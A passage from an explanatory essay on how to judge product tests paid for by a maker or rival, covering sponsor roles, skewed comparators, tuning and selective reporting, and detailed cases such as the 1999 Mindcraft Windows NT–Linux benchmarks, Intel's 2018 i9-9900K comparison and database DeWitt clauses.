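# When to Believe a Product Test Paid for by the Maker or a Rival

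## How a paid product test can mislead, and how to judge one

A commissioned product test is one that an outside body carries out at the request of the product's maker or a rival. Laboratories run such tests on server software, processors, medicines, implants and, more recently, AI models, and buyers see the results in advertisements, data sheets and journal articles. The sponsor is the party that pays for, commissions or hosts the test and gains from a particular result. The comparator is what the sponsor's product is tested against, which may be a rival product, a rival drug at some dose, or another configuration of the same machine.

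Typically, a buyer reads that an "independent" laboratory found one product better, but the seller paid for the test. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), the US agency that enforces advertising law, gives an invented example in its endorsement guides. Speed Ways, an internet provider, advertises the "Fastest ISP Service" based on findings by the Data Speed Testing Company. If Speed Ways commissioned and paid for the analysis, it should clearly disclose this, because the relationship would probably matter to anyone weighing the claim. Whoever paid, the advertisement is deceptive if the testing company lacks the expertise or did not run valid tests. In a real example, a 1999 comparison of Windows NT with Linux was done under contract to Microsoft and in Microsoft's own labs, as Webster reported in *Lies, Damn Lies and Benchmarks* (1999).

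### Why makers commission tests

Makers have the product, the money and the expertise. Before launch, only the maker has a new processor or drug. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier work on model access, notes that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. The drug and device industries funded 58% of US biomedical research in 2007, according to *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012). The maker's engineers also know best which settings matter and which faults to look for.

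Some testers work independently of the maker. The review site RTINGS says in *How We Make Money* that manufacturers do not pick the units it tests and that members' subscriptions help fund the lab. This approach works for products sold in shops, but not for an unapproved medicine or an unreleased chip.

Makers also buy tests because favorable results from an outsider help sell products. Principled Technologies, an American firm that tests computer hardware and software for its clients, promises in its brochure *Buyers' attention is a precious commodity* that results from a trusted third party will "build credibility for your products". But a rule against paid testing would also stop the many commissioned tests that buyers never see. SE Labs, a British company that tests security software, says in *Public and private testing* that most of its work is private, and that a vendor whose product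 does badly uses the data to improve it.

### The separate roles in a test

"Funded by the manufacturer" can describe very different arrangements, because a test involves at least seven jobs and the sponsor may do anywhere from one to all of them.

| Role | What the party that holds it can decide |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Which products to compare, and at what task |
| Paying | Whether the test happens, and whether the tester gets another contract |
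| Supplying the product | Which unit, batch or version the tester receives |
| Setting up | The configuration or dose of each product |
| Running the test | When to repeat, stop or discard a run |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how to combine the results |
| Publishing | Which results appear, when, and in what words |

In another of the Federal Trade Commission's examples, a drug company picks the overall subject of a study and pays a substantial share of the cost, while an outside research organisation writes the protocol and does the work. Even with this fairly clear division, the Commission wants any advertisement that cites the findings to disclose the payment. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* describes a wider range of arrangements, from trials where the company only supplies free drugs to trials it runs entirely and publishes without any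 academic author. A trial may not be independent even if its steering committee looks independent, since the sponsor often owns the data and academic authors often work under limits on what they may publish.

For this reason *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing protocols for randomised trials, says that trial planners should not only name the funder but also describe the role of the sponsor and funders in design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and any authority they hold over each. A reader of a server benchmark could reasonably ask for the same information.

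### How a result tilts without a false number

A test can mislead even when every measurement is real. In *Fair benchmarking considered difficult* (2018), Raasveldt and colleagues, database researchers in Amsterdam, built mock benchmarks that showed large performance differences where none should exist. A benchmark can favour a system "either by accident or on purpose", they write, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

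The simplest way to mislead is to compare the product with a weak alternative. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, listed several versions of this in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005). A drug can be tested against a treatment known to be inferior, against too low a dose of a competitor, which makes the competitor look weak, or against too high a dose, which makes it look toxic. Computing has close equivalents. In *AutoTuneBench*, a single-author company preprint, Chen (2026) accurately reported that the same small graphics-chip program ran at 10.6 times the speed of a naive first draft and 2.03 times the speed of the baseline from which the tuning had actually started.

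Anyone with a product to promote may test it against weak comparators, even without a sponsor. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of a collection of papers on machine learning for graph-structured data included at least one result for an existing method that was significantly worse than a published result for that method. The rate was lower for a family of tests with a maintained public leaderboard, where anyone can look up the best known score.

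Tuning means adjusting a product's settings to get its best result on a given test. When one product is tuned more than another, the effect can be larger than the difference the test is supposed to measure. *ACTS in Need* (2017), a paper on automatic configuration, reports that a simple change of parameters made the database MySQL more than 11 times faster. Many new system designs improve on old ones by only some percentage, or by a few times. A tester who tunes only one product could therefore report a large advantage for the worse design.

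This can happen in good faith. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes researchers who accept a poor score when a glitch slightly worsens a competing method's results, but who would search stubbornly for the bug if the method were their own. A hired laboratory is in much the same position when the sponsor's engineers are available to help and the rival's are not.

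The choice of workload or measure can favor one product even when every product is well tuned. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect of such choices in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They took a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival and varied four choices that its designers could reasonably have made differently: which datasets to include (nine options), which measure of accuracy to use (two), how to treat failed runs (four) and how to combine results across datasets (four). Across the resulting 288 versions of the study, twelve of the 13 methods came first or second at least once, and ten came last or tied for last at least once. Finding a favorable version also took little searching. When the researchers changed one choice at a time to improve a method's rank, 11 of the 13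 methods needed at most two changes to reach the best rank this procedure found.

Still, one method placed first or second in about half of all versions, so the ranks were not random and a strong product does tend to rank well. But the experiment shows that a narrow win on one workload under one measure is not trustworthy. The choice of measure and datasets moved the rankings most, and a sponsor who "only" sets the question can decide both. Even the individual machine matters. Chen found a configuration that was 17% faster on one computer and half a percent faster on another of the same model.

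Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results from a larger set, and it takes no skill in test design. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of datasets, demonstrates this by inventing a vacuous method and reporting only twenty datasets on which it beat a standard one. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows the same problem with two well-known algorithms. One is better on average over 66 datasets, but reporting only a handful of them can make the other look better.

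To guard against this danger, SE Labs requires vendors who join its comparative group tests to commit to publication before the test starts. But a vendor who pays for a report on its own product alone can decide whether to publish it after seeing the result. SE Labs suggests that readers can assemble their own comparison from these single-product reports, but makers with poor results may have kept theirs private.

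The last problem is that the tester hopes for repeat business, which can tilt every other choice slightly in one direction even if the sponsor never asks for it. Principled Technologies' *Who we are* says the firm looks for "the facts that make our clients' products shine" and wants to be a long-term partner. It adds of its clients' products that "while we may not discuss its weaknesses, we never lie". There is no reason to doubt that the firm never lies, but a report can contain only true statements and still leave out what a buyer most needed to know. The trade magazine Network Computing warned in *Vendorspeak Exposed!* (2003) that vendor-funded reports rarely show the company's product anywhere but on top. Bias may not require large contracts. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) cites work on reciprocity in which small gifts leave researchers with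 a sense of debt that they repay unconsciously.

### How far a favourable report should move a reader

A sponsored result can still be true. Industry-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor more often than government-sponsored ones (85% against 50% in one set of trials described in *Randomised trials in context*), but part of such a gap could have an innocent explanation. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites four possible explanations from a 2003 review, one of which is that companies choose to fund trials of drugs they already consider superior. A maker that has tested a product privately for years may commission a public test because it knows how well the product performs.

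A test result can be true even when readers have little reason to believe it. Whether they have good reason depends on what the test would have reported if the product were no better. The short calculation below illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that product A is better than product B. Picture 200 such claims, 100 true and 100 false. A strict test reports "better" for 90 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Of its 100 favourable reports 90 are right, so a reader who sees one should move from 50% to 90%. A lenient test reports "better" for 95 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. It produces 155 favourable reports, of which 95 are right, and the reader should move only to about 61%. In general, if p is the reader's starting belief, a the chance of a favourable report when the claim is true and b the chance when it is false, the new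 belief is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The lenient test is slightly better at recognising a good product, but a favourable result from it is weaker evidence because it also gives favourable results to so many bad ones. Every route in the previous pages raises b, the chance of a favourable result for a bad product. But if the lenient test reports "not better", the reader's estimate of the chance that the product is better should fall to about 11%, almost as low as the 10% that the strict test would justify. A published result that goes against its sponsor therefore deserves nearly full weight.

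Selective reporting can turn a strict test into a lenient one. If a sponsor runs the strict test twice, with independent errors each time, and publishes only a favourable result, the reader should be 84% confident that the product is better. If the sponsor runs it nine times, a product that is no better has a 61% chance of at least one favourable result, and the reader's confidence should be about 62%. A reader who does not know about the other eight attempts will still be 90% confident.

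In economic theory, whoever pays for a test can gain by choosing its design, even when the reader knows exactly how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows how the investigation works and that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent, so a flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge, reasoning correctly, convicts all 60.

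### Four groups of conditions

The safeguards that people have tried against these problems fall into four groups: test design, limits on sponsor influence, disclosure and reproducibility.

Test design covers what the product is compared with, how the products are tuned, what workload they run and what is measured. It also covers whether the tester fixed these choices before seeing results. Testers can commit to their choices publicly by preregistering the test, which means announcing the question, measures and analysis in advance. Boulesteix and Eugster add that the comparison should be the study's main purpose, that the researchers should be reasonably neutral, and that they should choose methods, data and criteria on rational grounds. The Federal Trade Commission applies a similar principle to endorsements. If a chiropractic association endorses a mattress for meeting the association's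 standards, it should have adopted those standards for mattresses in general, without that mattress's unique features in mind.

Limits on sponsor influence concern which of the seven roles the sponsor gives up and whether it can take them back when the result disappoints. SE Labs goes furthest by refusing to publish any comparison that a competitor has paid for, because it believes a sponsor's win "always lacks credibility" however good the test. Smith, writing about medicine, thought journals could insist that researchers control the decision to publish, but that this would probably not make much difference. He wanted public money for large trials that compare all the available treatments.

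Readers learn from disclosure who paid for a test, who held which role and what else the tester ran. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state their purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Such statements let a reader estimate b but do not lower it. The Federal Trade Commission recognises this limit in its example of a headphone website that sells higher places in its rankings. It says that telling visitors about the payments would be inadequate because the payments determine the order.

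A test is reproducible if someone with no tie to the sponsor can run it again and get the same result. *Database management system performance comparisons* (2023), a review of the research literature, would treat an empirical study without reproducible evidence as its authors' opinion. Full disclosure is no substitute for reproducibility. *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of eleven AI systems, was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. The paper discloses this, gives the cost of the runs to the cent ($245.99), and concedes that its private test material is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Secrecy can be justified, because AI developers may train on questions that become public. ISED suggests that impartial third parties keep some of the test material private and run tests on it.

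If the original tester gave the comparison product the wrong settings, repeating the test exactly will produce the same skewed result. To help a buyer, a rerun must let someone change the settings and measure again, preferably with the losing side's experts present.

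## Two performance tests that were run again: Windows NT against Linux (1999) and Intel against AMD (2018)

Linux, a free operating system, had lost badly to Microsoft's Windows NT in a comparison that Microsoft paid for. In June 1999, two engineers from Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, went to a magazine publisher's laboratory to tune Linux themselves for a rerun. In October 2018, an American testing firm reran its own comparison of an Intel processor with an AMD one, four days after publishing it, because reviewers had found a setting that hurt the AMD machine's performance. The sponsors' products, Windows NT and the Intel processor, won again, mostly by smaller margins.

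### A test ordered in reply to another test

The quarrel over NT and Linux began in January 1999, when the trade magazine Sm@rt Reseller compared the two as web servers on a small machine with one processor and 64 megabytes of memory. Linux won easily. *NT vs. Linux Server Benchmark Comparisons*, a survey by the programmer Dan Kegel, describes this test and most of those that followed. Microsoft then hired Mindcraft, a small Californian testing firm, to run the same benchmark programs on a much larger server, according to the questions and answers in the firm's *Open Benchmark*. Mindcraft's test was a counter-benchmark, which is a test published in reply to another, usually by the loser.

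Mindcraft ran its tests from 10 to 13 March on a Dell server with four processors, four network cards and a fast array of eight disks. Up to 144 PCs, half running Windows 95 and half Windows 98, sent requests to the server. On Linux, the program Apache answered requests for web pages and Samba shared files with the PCs. Mindcraft published the peak results on 13 April in *A File and Web Server Comparison* (1999). NT delivered 286.7 megabits of files a second, 2.5 times as much as Linux's 114.6. NT also answered 3,771 web requests a second against 1,000 for Linux, which Mindcraft reported in its headline as 3.7 times faster.

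Peak speeds alone give an incomplete comparison. With 16 PCs requesting files, Linux was 26% faster than NT. In the web test, Linux reached its peak of 1,000 requests a second under a load of 160 simultaneous requests, then fell 93%, to 68 a second, when Mindcraft raised the load by 40%, to 224. That looks more like a fault than the limit of a slow product. Mindcraft partly recognised this when its testers restarted Apache during a run and the server's speed climbed back to within 30% of the peak. Mindcraft still published the drop as a finding about Linux and Apache under heavy load.

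Mindcraft named its sponsor, Microsoft, on page 16 of a 20-page report. The press release that Mindcraft (1999) sent out the same day quotes a Microsoft product manager on the value of such data but does not mention that his company had paid for it. The trade press caught this within a day, as The Register's *Linux camp slashes out at 'NT beats Linux' survey* (1999) shows. But on 21 April a South African press text, ITWeb's *Microsoft Windows NT 4.0 out performs Linux* (1999), still credited the figures to "independent research". Mindcraft's description of the test lab also left out that the lab belonged to Microsoft, which came out about three weeks later.

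### Unequal tuning, line by line

Mindcraft published its settings for both systems, so readers could compare them. On NT, the testers assigned each of the four network cards to its own processor so that no single processor had to handle all the traffic. They also raised the cards' buffers well above the defaults and enlarged the file system's log and the TCP window, which is the amount of data a machine may send before it has to wait for an acknowledgement. The settings listed for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are mostly installation steps, such as following Red Hat's upgrade instructions, fetching the latest disk driver, and switching on support for several processors. Mindcraft adjusted Samba and Apache but did little to tune the operating system they ran on.

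LWN's *A look at the Mindcraft report* (1999) compiled problems spotted by readers of Linux Weekly News, an online newsletter. Linux holds newly written files in memory before sending them to disk. People had doubled the speed of busy Samba servers by adjusting how it does this and the size of the file cache, but Mindcraft changed neither. The kernel it chose, version 2.2.2, had known trouble exchanging data with Windows machines, and all 144 client PCs ran Windows. The next version had come out on 8 March, two days before testing began. Mindcraft had also set a Samba option that made the server do extra work on every file name, which slows machines with several processors the most. Apache apparently logged every request to the system disk during the test, while NT kept its log on the fast array and didn't write to it until the test was over.

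If the change to the file cache had doubled the Linux file server's speed, NT's lead would have dropped from 2.5 times to 1.25 times, but nobody could tell from a list of settings whether it would have. LWN's editors were careful about this, and they also listed complaints they thought were mistaken. One was that Linux could use less than one of the server's 4 gigabytes of memory, but Mindcraft had limited NT to one gigabyte as well. Giving Mindcraft the benefit of the doubt, the editors concluded that it had an NT expert at hand but no Linux expert, and they asked for a rerun.

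Mindcraft blamed the Linux side for the missing expertise. It had posted requests on newsgroups, which were public discussion boards, and "received no relevant responses". Salon's *Microsoft's flawed Linux vs. NT shootout* (1999) traced the request to someone who signed himself "Will" and whose message came from a computer on Microsoft's network. On 11 March, the second of four days of testing, he asked three newsgroups how to get the most out of Apache on a large Linux server. He did not say that the answers would go into a comparison with NT. One person replied at length and asked for more details, but never got them. "Will" told Salon that he was an intermediary for Mindcraft, denied working for Microsoft, and said that mentioning either company would have brought him only insults. The journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that Mindcraft had phoned Red Hat once and reached a help line for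 novices with installation problems.

A tester is unlikely to get much help from experts on the competing product if he starts looking for them after the test has begun and hides his reason. Salon's reporter still doubted that an open request would have brought advice good enough to improve Linux's score significantly, and his doubt turned out to be reasonable.

### The invitation and its terms

Mindcraft repeated the test that spring, again in a lab at Microsoft, with advice by email from several leading developers, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Torvalds complained to Salon that the developers could only guess at the cause of the low scores because nobody would give them access to the machine. Mindcraft held back the results and in early May announced an "open benchmark" instead. LWN reported that Torvalds could invite anyone to tune Linux, Samba and Apache, and that Red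 Hat could send anyone it chose.

One condition was that the client PCs run Windows 95 or 98. In *Open Benchmark Invitation*, the Samba developer Jeremy Allison (1999) answered on 4 May that he would take part only if the testers also used PCs running Windows NT. He said that otherwise he would publicly refuse and publish his own measurements.

Samba performed better with NT clients, and in a test that the trade weekly PC Week published six days later, the clients' operating system determined which server came out ahead. On a four-processor server, NT delivered 337 megabits a second to Windows 95 PCs but only 150 to PCs running NT. Blunk (1999) pointed out in *Response to Microsoft* that Samba, which delivered up to 197, was 31% ahead with NT clients. Blunk added that Linux had answered 2,100 web requests a second in PC Week's test, more than double Mindcraft's figure, on processors that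 were only 25% faster. Microsoft had just put out a statement urging the Linux side to accept Mindcraft's challenge. Blunk complained that it cited PC Week's test but left out the results with NT clients.

### The rerun at PC Week Labs

PC Week's staff oversaw the open benchmark in Foster City, California, from 14 to 19 June. Red Hat sent two engineers and Microsoft sent three. *Open Benchmark*, by Mindcraft's president, Bruce Weiner (1999), describes three phases. In Phase 1 Mindcraft set up Linux as it had for the unpublished spring test. In Phase 2 Red Hat tuned the same versions of the software. In Phase 3 both sides could use the latest software and any settings, and the testers added single-processor runs and runs with NT clients, as Allison had demanded.

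NT beat Linux in every comparison. The table compares the peak results on four processors in June with those in April. The June web figures are PC Week's, as reported by Thurrott (1999) in *NT beats Linux again in performance tests*, and the June file-server ratios are Weiner's.

| Four-processor server | April 1999 | June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests per second, NT | 3,771 | 4,166 |
| Web requests per second, Linux | 1,000 | 1,842 |
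| NT's web speed as a multiple of Linux's | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| NT's web lead in percent | 277% | 126% |
| NT's file-serving multiple, Windows 95 or 98 clients | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| NT's file-serving multiple, Windows NT clients | not tested | 1.9 |

Press accounts of the change are confusing. In one carried by Linux Today, NT's web performance in June was "126 percent better", compared with an original difference of "400 percent". The 126% is NT's lead over Linux, but the 400% is apparently NT's performance as a percentage of Linux's, rounded up from 377%. NT's lead actually fell from 277% to 126%. Thurrott calls the June result an advantage of 226%, which is again NT's performance as a percentage of Linux's. He also compares file-server speeds of 338.3 megabits a second for NT and 155.9 for Linux. Judging by Weiner's figures, the NT number comes from the runs with Windows 95 clients and the Linux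 number from the runs with NT clients.

In file serving under the same conditions as in April, NT's lead over Linux did not shrink. Going by Weiner's ratio, Linux delivered about 125 megabits a second to Windows 95 PCs. After months of criticism and a week of expert attention, that was only 9% more than in April, far short of the doubling some critics had hoped for. With one processor, NT was 1.5 times as fast as Linux. With four, it was at least twice as fast except when the client PCs ran NT.

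NT won even there, reversing PC Week's result from May. Its speed with NT clients had nearly doubled, from 150 megabits a second to 294. Mindcraft attributed the increase to the way the disks were set up. PC Week had used a slower arrangement that stores spare data in case a disk fails, while the June testers used a faster one and split the array into four parts. The May test, which critics had cited against Mindcraft, seems to have had its own tuning problem, a poorly configured NT system.

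Weiner writes that the rerun vindicated Mindcraft's reputation, because Red Hat's results for Linux in Phase 2 matched Mindcraft's in Phase 1. But Phase 1 used the settings of the spring test, for which Torvalds, Allison and others had already supplied advice and patches. The match therefore shows only that Mindcraft could tune Linux about as well as Red Hat once it had that help. Nobody at PC Week's labs ran the April configuration, so the rerun cannot show that it was fair.

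Linux rose from 1,000 web requests a second to 1,842, and no one has properly separated the causes. Weiner credits 14 or 15% to Red Hat's work in Phase 3, which brought newer software and better use of memory. Linux must therefore have been answering about 1,600 requests a second in Phase 1, before Red Hat changed anything. By then it had a newer kernel, a newer Apache and the developers' advice. The server's processors also had twice as much built-in fast memory, and the client PCs were faster. Kegel guessed that kernel fixes explained most of the change.

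The laboratory also affected the result. Linux collapsed under load in the spring test at Microsoft, as it did in the April report. It did not collapse at PC Week's labs with the same server model, software versions and settings. Weiner concluded that a bug in Linux had interacted with something in the Microsoft test bed. If Mindcraft had only repeated its test at Microsoft, the collapse would probably have seemed a reliable result.

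The rerun showed why Linux was slower. Red Hat's engineers replaced Apache with Zeus, a faster web server program, but performance peaked at almost the same point, so Apache was not the problem. The bottleneck was the kernel's networking code, which could use only one processor at a time, a limit that tuning could not have removed. Adding three processors raised Linux's web speed by 42% and NT's by 124%.

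Linux Today reported that everyone involved agreed the test had been fair. The supervision did have small gaps. The two Red Hat engineers left to catch a flight before the last NT runs, which PC Week's staff watched, and Mindcraft reused NT's four-processor result from Phase 1 for the final web comparison. Doug Ledford, one of the engineers, objected instead that the workload did not represent how Red Hat's customers used their servers.

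### Other machines, other winners

Ledford's objection was serious because the rerun had kept the hardware and workload specified in Microsoft's original order. Other testers changed both. The German computer magazine c't used a four-processor Siemens server with two network cards and wrote its own test software, to get closer to the conditions of a real web server. In *Linux and Apache performance, Update*, its tester Jürgen Schmidt (1999) found differences of about 10% with one card and wrote that Linux clearly lost with two. According to Kegel's survey, Linux equalled or beat NT in c't's one-card tests with realistic numbers of files.

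The number of network cards mattered so much because each card that Mindcraft and c't used could carry at most 100 megabits, or 12.5 megabytes, a second. NT peaked at 22.4 megabytes a second in Mindcraft's test, more than a single card could carry. A server with four cards and four processors was close to ideal for showing NT's advantage. With one card, the cable would have limited both systems to the same speed, if Linux could fill it, and NT's advantage would not have appeared.

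The order reversed on small machines. In September 1999, PC Magazine tested single-processor servers with 128 megabytes of memory, without tuning either system, and Linux scored about 50% higher because NT used the disk more often. The magazine noted that a competent NT administrator could have closed the gap with simple changes. Leaving both systems untuned can therefore favour one side, just as tuning one more carefully than the other can.

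Before the June rerun of the Mindcraft test, Alan Cox, a leading kernel developer, argued that Apache's developers had optimised it for real use and that it was the wrong program for such crude benchmarks. Kegel (1999), in *Re: Preparations for ZD's upcoming Apache/Linux benchmark*, replied that any bottleneck a benchmark runs into might be a real one for somebody. Kegel seems right. A buyer with a large server and several network cards learned something true from the rerun, and so did the people who could repair the kernel.

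Linux developers did fix the problem, though it took longer than the "matter of weeks" predicted in one press account. They worked on the networking code in the next series of kernels, and Red Hat released TUX, a web server that runs inside the kernel. In June 2000 Dell reported results on SPECweb99, an industry benchmark with strict rules on what a company may report. Linux with TUX scored 4,200 on a four-processor server, and Windows 2000 scored 1,600 on the same hardware. By April 2001 Microsoft had a comparable add-on and a score of 8,001 on an eight-processor Dell, on which Linux had reached 7,500. Whichever side had worked on the problem most recently seems to have led in these tests.

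### Intel's processor and AMD's missing cores

Intel announced the Core i9-9900K, an eight-core processor, on 8 October 2018. On the same day, Principled Technologies published a comparison of eight processors in 19 games, which Intel had commissioned. The main rival was AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X, which also has eight cores and cost $299 against Intel's $488. In these tests, Intel's chip was up to 50% faster. Buyers could order it immediately, but independent reviewers had agreed not to publish their own measurements until 19 October, so for eleven days buyers had almost no figures except those Intel had commissioned.

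Principled Technologies had listed its settings, and within two days the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed had gone through them and published a video attacking the test. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Stands Behind Controversial Tests That Favored Its CPU Over AMD's* sets out three complaints, about memory, cooling and a mode that switched off cores.

The worst problem was Game Mode, an option in AMD's control software. AMD made it for Threadripper, its line of very large desktop processors, some with 32 cores. Many games run badly on that many cores, so Game Mode switches off half of them. On the eight-core 2700X, it leaves only four. In *Ashes of the Singularity*, a strategy game that makes heavy use of many cores, the original report gave 57.3 frames a second for Intel and 38.3 for AMD, a lead of about 50% for Intel.

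The updated report, Principled Technologies' *PC gaming processor study* (2018), gives slightly different figures for the same set-up, with Intel at 55.8 frames a second and AMD's 2700X at 35.5, a lead of 57%. Switching to AMD's default setting, Creator Mode, raised the 2700X to 47.4 frames a second and cut Intel's lead by about 40 percentage points, to 18%.

The firm's co-founder, Bill Catchings, explained the mistake in *New Results Posted for Gaming Processors Testing* (Catchings, 2018). His staff had begun with the Threadripper chips, for which AMD recommended Game Mode and on which it raised most scores. They then used it on every AMD chip "for consistency". In the published data, Game Mode did help the 32-core Threadripper, which ran the shooting game *Far Cry 5* at 109 frames a second with it and 45 without it. But it slowed the 2700X from 113 frames a second to 103. The same setting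 can suit one product and slow another, so the testers would have done better to leave Game Mode off on the 2700X.

The complaint about memory was weaker. Tom's Hardware believed that Intel's system used a profile with fast memory timings while AMD's board had to set its own, probably slower ones. Catchings replied that his staff had used the equivalent profile on the AMD boards and had run AMD's memory faster, at 2,933 megahertz against Intel's 2,666. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Principled Technologies* accepted that the charge had apparently been unfair, and blamed the firm for leaving this setting out of its first report. It still considered the setup poor for AMD, because running four large memory modules at that speed can force a board to use slower timings. The firm's published settings had helped outsiders find a real error quickly, but the omission of this one led them to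 suspect another error that probably did not exist.

The Intel chip had a large cooler from the specialist maker Noctua, while the 2700X had the one AMD includes in the box. Principled Technologies defended AMD's cooler as a good one for a chip running at its normal speed, and kept it for the retest. Tom's Hardware's *Principled Technologies Releases Updated Test Results* estimates that the difference in coolers would probably have little or no effect in open air and more in a cramped case, but nobody measured the effect on these machines.

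### What the retest did to the average

Principled Technologies published the new results on 12 October. KitGuru's *Retested Intel i9-9900K comparisons show just 12 percent increase over AMD’s Ryzen* compared an average lead of 12% with the original claim of 50%, which was a maximum, so the correction looks larger than it was. Based on one main result per game from the updated report, Intel's median lead was 17% with AMD in Game Mode and 12% in Creator Mode. The mean lead fell from 23% to 16%. Other outlets reported averages of 15% or more, and the choice between mean and median explains much of the disagreement.

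The retest nearly confirmed the claim of "up to 50 percent". Intel still led by 48% in the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, which gained almost nothing from the extra cores. In three of the 19 games, the 2700X scored higher in Game Mode on the main measure. The setting distorted some results greatly and most others by a few points, so a reader could not have corrected the original table by subtracting a fixed amount from each figure.

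Catchings at first "categorically" denied any dishonesty and said he was confident in the results. Two days later he apologised for not having tested both modes. Intel first said that the data matched what its own laboratories had seen. After the retest, it said that it was pleased with the additional tests and that they still showed the 9900K to be "the world's best gaming processor". Neither Tom's Hardware, which asked Intel and Principled Technologies for comment, nor HotHardware's *Flawed Benchmark Update Shows Pricey Intel Core i9-9900K Much Closer To AMD* printed a reply from AMD. HotHardware saw no ill intent, since gaming tests were not Principled Technologies' daily work. That is plausible, but it also means that Intel had hired a firm without much practice in this kind of test to produce the only figures buyers would see before the reviews.

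### Why two cases do not make a rule

In both disputes the original winner won again, though by a smaller margin on most measures. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that commissioned tests are right about the winner and exaggerate only the margin.

When the winner's lead shrinks in a rerun, it is partly because of how people correct these tests. Critics who support the loser look for mistakes that hurt the loser, and fixing those can only help it. The lead grows only if someone also improves the winner's settings, as Microsoft's engineers did with NT's disks in June 1999.

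The sponsors also had reason to expect to win again. Mindcraft already had the results of its unpublished spring test when it proposed the open benchmark, and Intel had its own laboratory data. A company that expected to lose a rerun would be less likely to welcome one. Both tests involved famous products with thousands of knowledgeable, angry supporters, and the testers had published detailed settings. A skewed test of a product few people care about, published without settings, would probably never be rerun or counted.

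The two reruns also differed in how much of the original results they could have overturned. In 1999 the rival's engineers tuned their own product while a third party watched. In 2018 the firm that had made the mistake corrected it alone, still under Intel's commission, and decided for itself which complaints to act on. Neither rerun changed the sponsor's basic choice of what to test, and that choice mattered in the 1999 case, because the winner changed when magazines compared NT and Linux on smaller machines.

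Even without these problems, two cases would be too few. If the original winner won again in only 22% of all reruns, the original winners would still win both of two reruns about one time in twenty. And that calculation assumes that the two cases are a random sample.

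## Database benchmarks: bans on publishing, outside audits and the Databricks–Snowflake dispute

Critics could challenge the Windows NT and Intel tests in detail because the testers had published their settings and others were free to run and publish their own tests. Since the 1980s, however, many makers of database software, which stores a company's records and answers queries about them, have forbidden customers to publish performance tests. The industry also has a council that writes common tests and requires an outside auditor to check the results. Both the bans and the audits came up in a November 2021 dispute between Databricks and Snowflake, which sell cloud databases for analysing very large amounts of data.

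### The Wisconsin Benchmark

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine and wanted to measure its speed, but no standard test existed, so he and two colleagues wrote one. It consisted of an artificial database, with tables of up to 10,000 rows, and 32 queries for basic operations such as selecting rows, joining tables and changing records. In *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill used it to compare two versions of a database called INGRES with a specialised machine, the IDM 500. A longer version covered three conventional systems and two database machines. In a note dated 14 December, DeWitt (1983) warned its readers that the results did not show how any of the systems would perform with many users at once.

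Oracle's database did unusually badly, according to Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*. DeWitt recalled in Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called his department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university did not fire him. Michael Stonebraker, a co-creator of INGRES, also phoned DeWitt to complain, but Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database* adds that the two men stayed friends. Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade anyone to publish benchmarks without its approval. Other vendors copied the term, now called a DeWitt clause, though IBM still had none in 2002.

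In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt argues that the test became influential mainly because it named real products. Each vendor answered with new figures for its next release, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared as the slow products improved. DeWitt concluded that vendors had wasted some time on these "benchmark wars" but that customers had clearly gained. He and others later wrote two tests for many simultaneous users. To avoid another war, they measured only one system in each study, and vendors ignored both tests. DeWitt later considered this caution a mistake, though he thought the lack of a single headline number had also hurt the tests.

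### What a ban does to the published record

In *The DeWitt Clause*, Ozar quotes Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database, which requires the company's written approval before anyone discloses benchmark results. benchANT, a firm that benchmarks databases, found that some vendors of vector databases (a newer type that searches by similarity) forbid customers even to run a test.

An invented example shows how a clause of the first kind works. Ten customers each compare database A with database B, honestly and at their own expense. A wins six times and B wins four times. With no clauses, the public sees all ten results and can tell that the products are probably similar. If only A's maker has a clause, it can approve the six tests that A won and refuse the other four, so the public sees six wins for A and none for B. The published record is then what a dishonest sponsor would have picked,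 even though nobody took money or misreported a number.

B's maker now has good reason to add a clause too, which may be why the clauses spread so quickly. Once it does, publishing any comparison requires both makers' approval. The loser of each comparison can refuse, and the public then sees none of the ten.

Makers can still publish tests of their own products because they need nobody's permission. Researchers also publish comparisons with the product names removed, so academic papers often refer to a "DBMS-X", as Olsson and Xin explain in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Such a paper can advance research but is useless to someone choosing a product. Cube also points out that some people who are not allowed to publish a test will not run it at all. A buyer who finds no bad results for a product therefore cannot tell whether it is good, whether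 nobody tested it, or whether its maker refused permission to publish.

### The TPC and its rules

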